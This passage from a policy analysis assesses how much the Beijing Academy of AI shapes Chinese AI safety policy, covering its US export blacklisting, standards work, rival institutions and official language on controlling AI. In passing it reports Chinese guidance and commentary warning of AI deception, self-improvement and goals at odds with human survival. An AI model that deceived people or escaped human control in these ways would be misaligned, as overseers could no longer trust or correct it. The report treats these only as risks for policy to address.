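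Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, in 2025 named Sheehan among those who see Chinese and Western views of safety converging. Colville's main evidence was standards from China's internet regulator that require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. A Chinese company can therefore truthfully say that it tests its models for safety even when much of the testing is political.

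*Guided Intelligence*, a later report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found a similar problem in translation. The Chinese text of a 2025 government framework on AI safety warns of threats to "ideological security", but the English version omits the phrase. The report still calls it "beyond question" that influential Chinese scientists take the risks of superintelligence seriously, but it judges the government's commitment to be limited.

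These critics don't disagree with Sheehan about the scientists. They have strong evidence that officials use the language of safety to enforce political control. They have weaker evidence that officials don't also fear losing control of AI, because a government can want both obedient chatbots and machines it can switch off. BAAI's FlagEval platform tests for both political slander and help with cyberattacks.

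Newer evidence has not settled the question. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly of "loss of control" over AI, apparently for the first time. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, wrote that it was still unclear whether China's leaders shared the international safety community's concern about alignment. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a meaningful shift now that Chinese models were close to the frontier, but could not say whether the shift was opportunistic.

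### The American blacklisting

The US government has judged BAAI on different grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) put BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology under export restrictions from 25 March 2025. The bureau accused both of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation, and wrote that "these entities" had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". It did not say which of them had developed what, so it isn't clear whether it was accusing BAAI of making chips. It listed both on the same floor of a Beijing building but didn't explain how they were connected.

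The bureau published no evidence of a military project, customer or purchase. By law, a listing must rest on "specific and articulable facts", and a committee from several departments decides, so officials may well have had secret evidence that outsiders can't check. The IAPS paper, which reviewed open sources five months earlier, had recommended BAAI as a partner for international cooperation. It described Peng Cheng Lab as less suitable because of its close military links but raised no such objection to BAAI.

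BAAI called its listing on the US Entity List a "mistake" and asked Washington to reverse it. Chen reported in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation* that BAAI described itself as "non-governmental" and pointed to about 200 open-source models with nearly 600 million downloads. MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025) quotes it as saying the decision had no "factual basis". Cheng's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025), in the state-run China Daily, reports that BAAI also cited its part in international safety dialogues.

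None of this disproves the accusation, because an army can download an open model as easily as anyone else, and an institute can release some work while keeping other work private. But military use of a public BAAI model would not show that BAAI built it for defence.

The damage to safety cooperation that The Wire China foresaw would be mostly indirect. The restrictions apply to goods, software and technology, so they don't stop an American scientist from speaking at a BAAI forum. But universities and companies may prefer to avoid working with BAAI, and testing models together would be harder than issuing a joint statement. An undated record from OpenSanctions, a database of official watchlists, shows BAAI on both the American list and a Taiwanese export-control list. Quick removal from the American list was never likely, because the committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous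 to remove one.

Even if the accusation of defence work is true, it doesn't show that BAAI's safety work is insincere. Different people in one institute can do the two kinds of work, and the same person can want a stronger army and still fear losing control of AI. Gao Wen, who runs Peng Cheng Lab and wrote the 2021 paper with Huang, has warned that AGI could lead to human extinction. Zhou, Ng and Tse cite an engineer on a committee of China's Central Military Commission who wrote that loss of control over AI could threaten humanity's existence. As Sheehan recalls, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War to prevent accidental nuclear explosions, while both countries kept their weapons. Proven defence work would be harder to reconcile with the Beijing AI Principles, which say that AI should not be used to harm human beings.

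## How much does BAAI influence national policy?

BAAI can't make rules, so it can only influence policy through officials who can. Several analysts who write about BAAI rely on a model of Chinese policymaking from Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), which describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. A change in the world, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology determine how officials understand the problem and which solutions they won't consider. Scholars, scientists, journalists and companies debate solutions in the "world of ideas", and ministries and party bodies turn some of those proposals into rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers.

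The 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms shows how outsiders can add to a policy they didn't start. The party wanted control over the news that apps such as ByteDance's showed people. While officials worked on that, academics and journalists documented how algorithms pushed food-delivery workers into dangerous conditions, and the final regulation included protections for those workers. Xi doesn't seem to have managed the details. According to Sheehan, Xi's speeches set a direction, while individual provisions often originate with think tanks or academics.

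Sheehan argued in 2024 that senior scientists often have a stronger voice in policy in China than in the United States. Academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them when developing policy. Technology executives, who often dominate the American debate, are less eager and less able to shape the Chinese one. This should help BAAI influence policy, since its chairman, Huang Tiejun, is a Peking University professor.

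Companies also influence policy, so this contrast is easy to overstate. Tencent replaced the word "deepfakes" with a milder term, "deep synthesis", which ended up in the title of a national regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that China's leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings after DeepSeek's success. Singer and colleagues note that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both the premier and Xi. If company founders now talk to the top leaders directly, the professors have lost some of their advantage.

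### Ways in

BAAI's best-documented contribution is to technical standards. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that BAAI had worked on at least three national standards. Two set general requirements for large models and methods for evaluating them, and another covers representing and compressing neural networks. Lin Yonghua, BAAI's chief engineer, also chairs the group writing an international standard for evaluating language models at the IEEE, an engineers' association. This work is weak evidence of influence over policy on AI risk, because compression has almost nothing to do with safety and the two standards on large models were still drafts in October 2024.

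Huang also represents BAAI as a vice-chair of an expert committee on AI governance that the China Cyberspace Security Association set up in October 2023. Shanghai AI Laboratory holds the other vice-chair position. This committee is separate from the one that advises the science ministry, MOST. The association's committee later published the first officially promoted collection of Chinese text for language models, which helps developers more than it restrains them.

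BAAI also influences policy less directly, through public opinion. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that scientists like Huang are among the most authoritative domestic voices that Chinese people with a moderate interest in AI will hear. Their speeches therefore shape the opinions that the government has to deal with.

Public worry can move officials. In *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, a 2026 podcast interview with Grace Shao, Sheehan traces much of the government's concern about AI and jobs to an episode in Wuhan. A taxi company published an open letter attacking driverless cars, and a few days later one of Baidu's robotaxis hit a pedestrian. The online argument that followed clearly influenced officials' thinking. However, it was started by the letter and the accident rather than by a scientist, and none of these analysts has tried to measure whether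 Huang's warnings changed anyone's mind.

### The committee and its principles

The most promising evidence of influence concerns the national governance expert committee, a group of scholars and company figures that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. Singer and colleagues list Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, as a member. On 17 June 2019, about three weeks after BAAI released its principles, the committee issued eight principles of its own. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019) gives the full text in English.

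The two documents do resemble each other. The committee's eighth principle calls on developers to keep researching and anticipating risks from "increasingly advanced AI", much as BAAI's text does for AGI and superintelligence. Both also call for continuous efforts to make AI systems more controllable. But if the committee did borrow from BAAI, it left out the boldest parts, since its principles don't mention AGI or superintelligence or warn of a malicious race.

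Some of the shared vocabulary is older than both documents. The committee's preamble says AI should be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", a phrase Xi used in a 2018 speech. The table traces the idea of control from that speech to the Third Plenum, the July 2024 meeting where party leaders set economic and social policy.

| Date | Text | Issuer | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Speech | Xi Jinping | AI that is safe or secure, reliable and controllable |
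| May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | BAAI and partners | More controllable systems, and research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence |
| June 2019 | Governance Principles | National expert committee | More controllable systems, and research on the risks of increasingly advanced AI |
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms | National expert committee | AI that is always under human control |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi Jinping | AI that always remains under human control |
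| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Party leadership | Oversight systems to ensure AI safety |

The closest match is between the committee's 2021 norms and Xi's 2023 initiative. Sheehan writes that the norms had been non-binding guidance from a single ministry until the initiative echoed them and made human control a principle that top leaders endorsed. This is decent evidence that top leaders can adopt the committee's language.

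The link between BAAI and the 2021 norms is much less certain. "Controllable" may simply mean that the state can control the system, which is how Sheehan reads the phrase in leaders' older speeches. Keeping AI "under human control" is closer to safety researchers' concerns. The 2024 plenum's clause on AI safety doesn't mention human control. A provincial official's article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* followed the clause with a call for "frontier safety technology", but the article was commentary on the plenum's decision, not part of it.

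### Why the resemblance proves so little

Three weeks is very little time for a national committee to write and agree on a document, so the committee probably had a draft before BAAI published anything. Zeng may have brought BAAI's ideas to the committee, or the committee's ideas to BAAI, or his own ideas to both. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American research institute that works on AI risk, identifies him by his post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His seat on the committee gave BAAI a possible channel to it, but does not show that BAAI used that channel.

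Tsinghua had a more senior connection to the government. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor, chaired the committee when it issued the 2021 norms. Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, which is roughly China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who is also at Tsinghua, led the drafting of another set of AI principles in 2019, which also said that AI should be safe or secure and controllable. If BAAI deserves credit because its wording resembles the government's, so does Fu.

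MOST may also have influenced BAAI and the committee. It supports BAAI and takes advice from the committee, so both had reason to write principles the ministry would like. If BAAI repeated language that MOST already used, BAAI would look influential when MOST used that language again, even if it had no influence.

Huang's paper on the dangers of AGI raises a similar problem. It appeared in 2021, the same year as the norms on human control, but its co-author Gao Wen had much better access to the leadership than Huang did. As of August 2024, Gao was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, and he sits on several high-level advisory bodies. If the paper reached policymakers, it probably did so through Gao, who runs a different laboratory.

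Tencent's term "deep synthesis" is an example of stronger evidence of influence. The term was unusual and absent from the foreign debate about AI governance, and Tencent had promoted it while officials were still thinking about deepfakes. When it appeared in a regulation, it had few other possible sources. By contrast, Chinese leaders, Western scientists and half a dozen Chinese institutions were all talking about control. A drafter's account of the meetings, or a passage that officials could only have found in BAAI's text, would be much stronger evidence of BAAI's influence than another sentence that resembles its work.

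Even if BAAI shaped the committee's work, the committee advises a ministry that has lost influence over AI policy. In his interview with Shao, Sheehan says that MOST and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) led AI policy from 2017 to 2020. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then took over and wrote the first binding rules. Since about 2023, the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful economic planning body, has coordinated the other ministries.

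BAAI was founded when its ministry, MOST, was near the height of its influence over AI. The binding rules came later, and MOST didn't co-sign the ones on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. MOST still had some input, since Sheehan says the internet regulator often uses experts from think tanks linked to MOST or MIIT when it drafts rules. But he named two think tanks and four individuals who stood out in those debates, and none were from BAAI. This is only modest evidence against BAAI's influence, because those early rules dealt mainly with online content and BAAI's leaders were more interested in advanced AI.

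### BAAI and its rivals

In October 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* advised foreign AI safety institutes on which Chinese organisations to talk to. It considered organisations that had close links to the government and did at least one of the things that the British and American institutes do. It identified five as the most promising but didn't rank them.

| Institution | Type | Relevant work | Recommended for |
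|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Think tank within MIIT | Research and evaluations, standards, international cooperation | Evaluations |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research laboratory | Research and evaluations, standards, international cooperation | Research and evaluations, international cooperation |
| TC260 | Committee of the national standards body | Standards | Standards |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua | International cooperation | International cooperation |
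| BAAI | State-backed research laboratory | Research and evaluations, standards, international cooperation | International cooperation |

BAAI does all three kinds of work, but the paper recommends it only for international cooperation, on the grounds that promoting cooperation is probably its biggest contribution to AI safety. The recommendation is advice about whom to meet and does not measure BAAI's influence on national policy. The researchers preferred organizations with government links partly because they expected them to have more policy influence, but they did not test this assumption.

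The roles of BAAI's rivals reveal more about its influence than the recommendations do. BAAI has no position comparable to that of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which has tested AI systems since 2018 and has worked closely with the internet regulator. CAICT also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, through which 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments. It can therefore take an idea it likes almost directly to both a ministry and the main developers.

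TC260 has a different kind of power because it writes the documents that companies use to check their models. In February 2024 it published guidance on testing generative AI that encouraged developers to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement. Officials then began turning the guidance into a more authoritative national standard, but the draft they released in May left those risks out. A scientist's concern can therefore appear in an official document and still be dropped before it becomes a requirement. In September TC260 published a broader framework that included loss of human control, but following it was voluntary.

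Shanghai AI Laboratory resembles BAAI most closely, and it seems to have turned its research into policy advice more deliberately. In July 2024 it joined several influential policy advisers in asking governments to fund AI safety research as a public good, in a report for which Xue was the lead drafter. The laboratory could offer officials tests for dangerous capabilities and proposals for using those tests, whereas BAAI had put less effort into such tests.

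### A seat in CnAISDA

BAAI's conference has a small place in the history of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer and colleagues say the first sign that China might create its own AI safety institute came during a panel at the June 2024 conference. Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk, raised the subject, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. The Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight the following month, and CnAISDA launched in Paris in February 2025.

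BAAI probably didn't start this chain of events. The party had probably drafted most of the plenum's decision before the panel met, and the decision didn't mention a safety institute. Singer and colleagues trace the idea of an institute to the founding of the British and American ones in late 2023, which made some leading Chinese experts want one of their own. The conference gave these experts a useful place to say so in front of foreigners, though they would surely have found another.

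BAAI is one of several members of CnAISDA, and Singer and colleagues give it no leading role. They call Tsinghua the "intellectual and organizational nucleus" and note that the association's listed address and phone number are there. Tsinghua's governance institute co-hosted the launch with the Shanghai Qizhi Institute. Three of the four people they profile as helping to build the association are from Tsinghua (Fu, Xue and the computer scientist Andrew Yao), and the fourth is Zeng.

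Membership of CnAISDA doesn't bring much formal power either. In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Its main job was to represent China abroad, although it also advised the government. Singer and colleagues expect its real effect to come from the extra standing it gives its members. BAAI may gain less from this than Tsinghua, because being on the US Entity List could put off some of the foreigners CnAISDA was set up to meet. BAAI isn't isolated, though. Singapore has worked with it to find weaknesses in AI systems by deliberately attacking them.

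BAAI has competition as an adviser even in its own city. A Beijing official who wants advice on dangerous AI can now go to a specialist body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs. It works like a safety institute for the municipality and appears to test Chinese models.

### Who writes the rules in 2026?

By 2026 China required AI models to be registered and tested, and had detailed technical standards to support this. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) says that experts from industry, academia and government write those standards. BAAI's engineers fit that description, but so do hundreds of other people. The essay doesn't mention BAAI, but that is little evidence that BAAI lacks influence, because Sheehan was advising Americans on how to talk to China, not assessing who shapes Chinese policy. The essay also doesn't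 mention CAICT or TC260, and nobody doubts that they matter.

Other gaps in the evidence about BAAI should also be read with caution, because officials rarely publish the advice they receive. Sheehan says that even the planning commission's coordination of AI policy is mostly secret. And a BAAI professor who persuades a ministry may be recorded as a Peking University or Tsinghua professor. But the same secrecy covers BAAI's rivals, and analysts have still found much more evidence that Tsinghua and CAICT influence policy. BAAI therefore probably has less influence than they do, though how much less is uncertain.

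Official language has since moved closer to what Huang and Gao wrote in 2021. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that a November article in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The 2021 paper had also warned of an intelligence explosion, but the term has been common in English-language writing on AI for decades, so a party theorist could have found it in many other sources. The article may represent only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for a slowdown.

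In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) describe a policy community that is sceptical about slowing AI development but hasn't rejected the idea. Some of its influential members told them they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one response. The idea was not new to BAAI, since Huang had signed a letter calling for a pause three years earlier. But when Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, proposed a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China in a September 2026 essay, the foreign ministry and state media gave China's official answer within days, with the ministry calling the essay "fearmongering".
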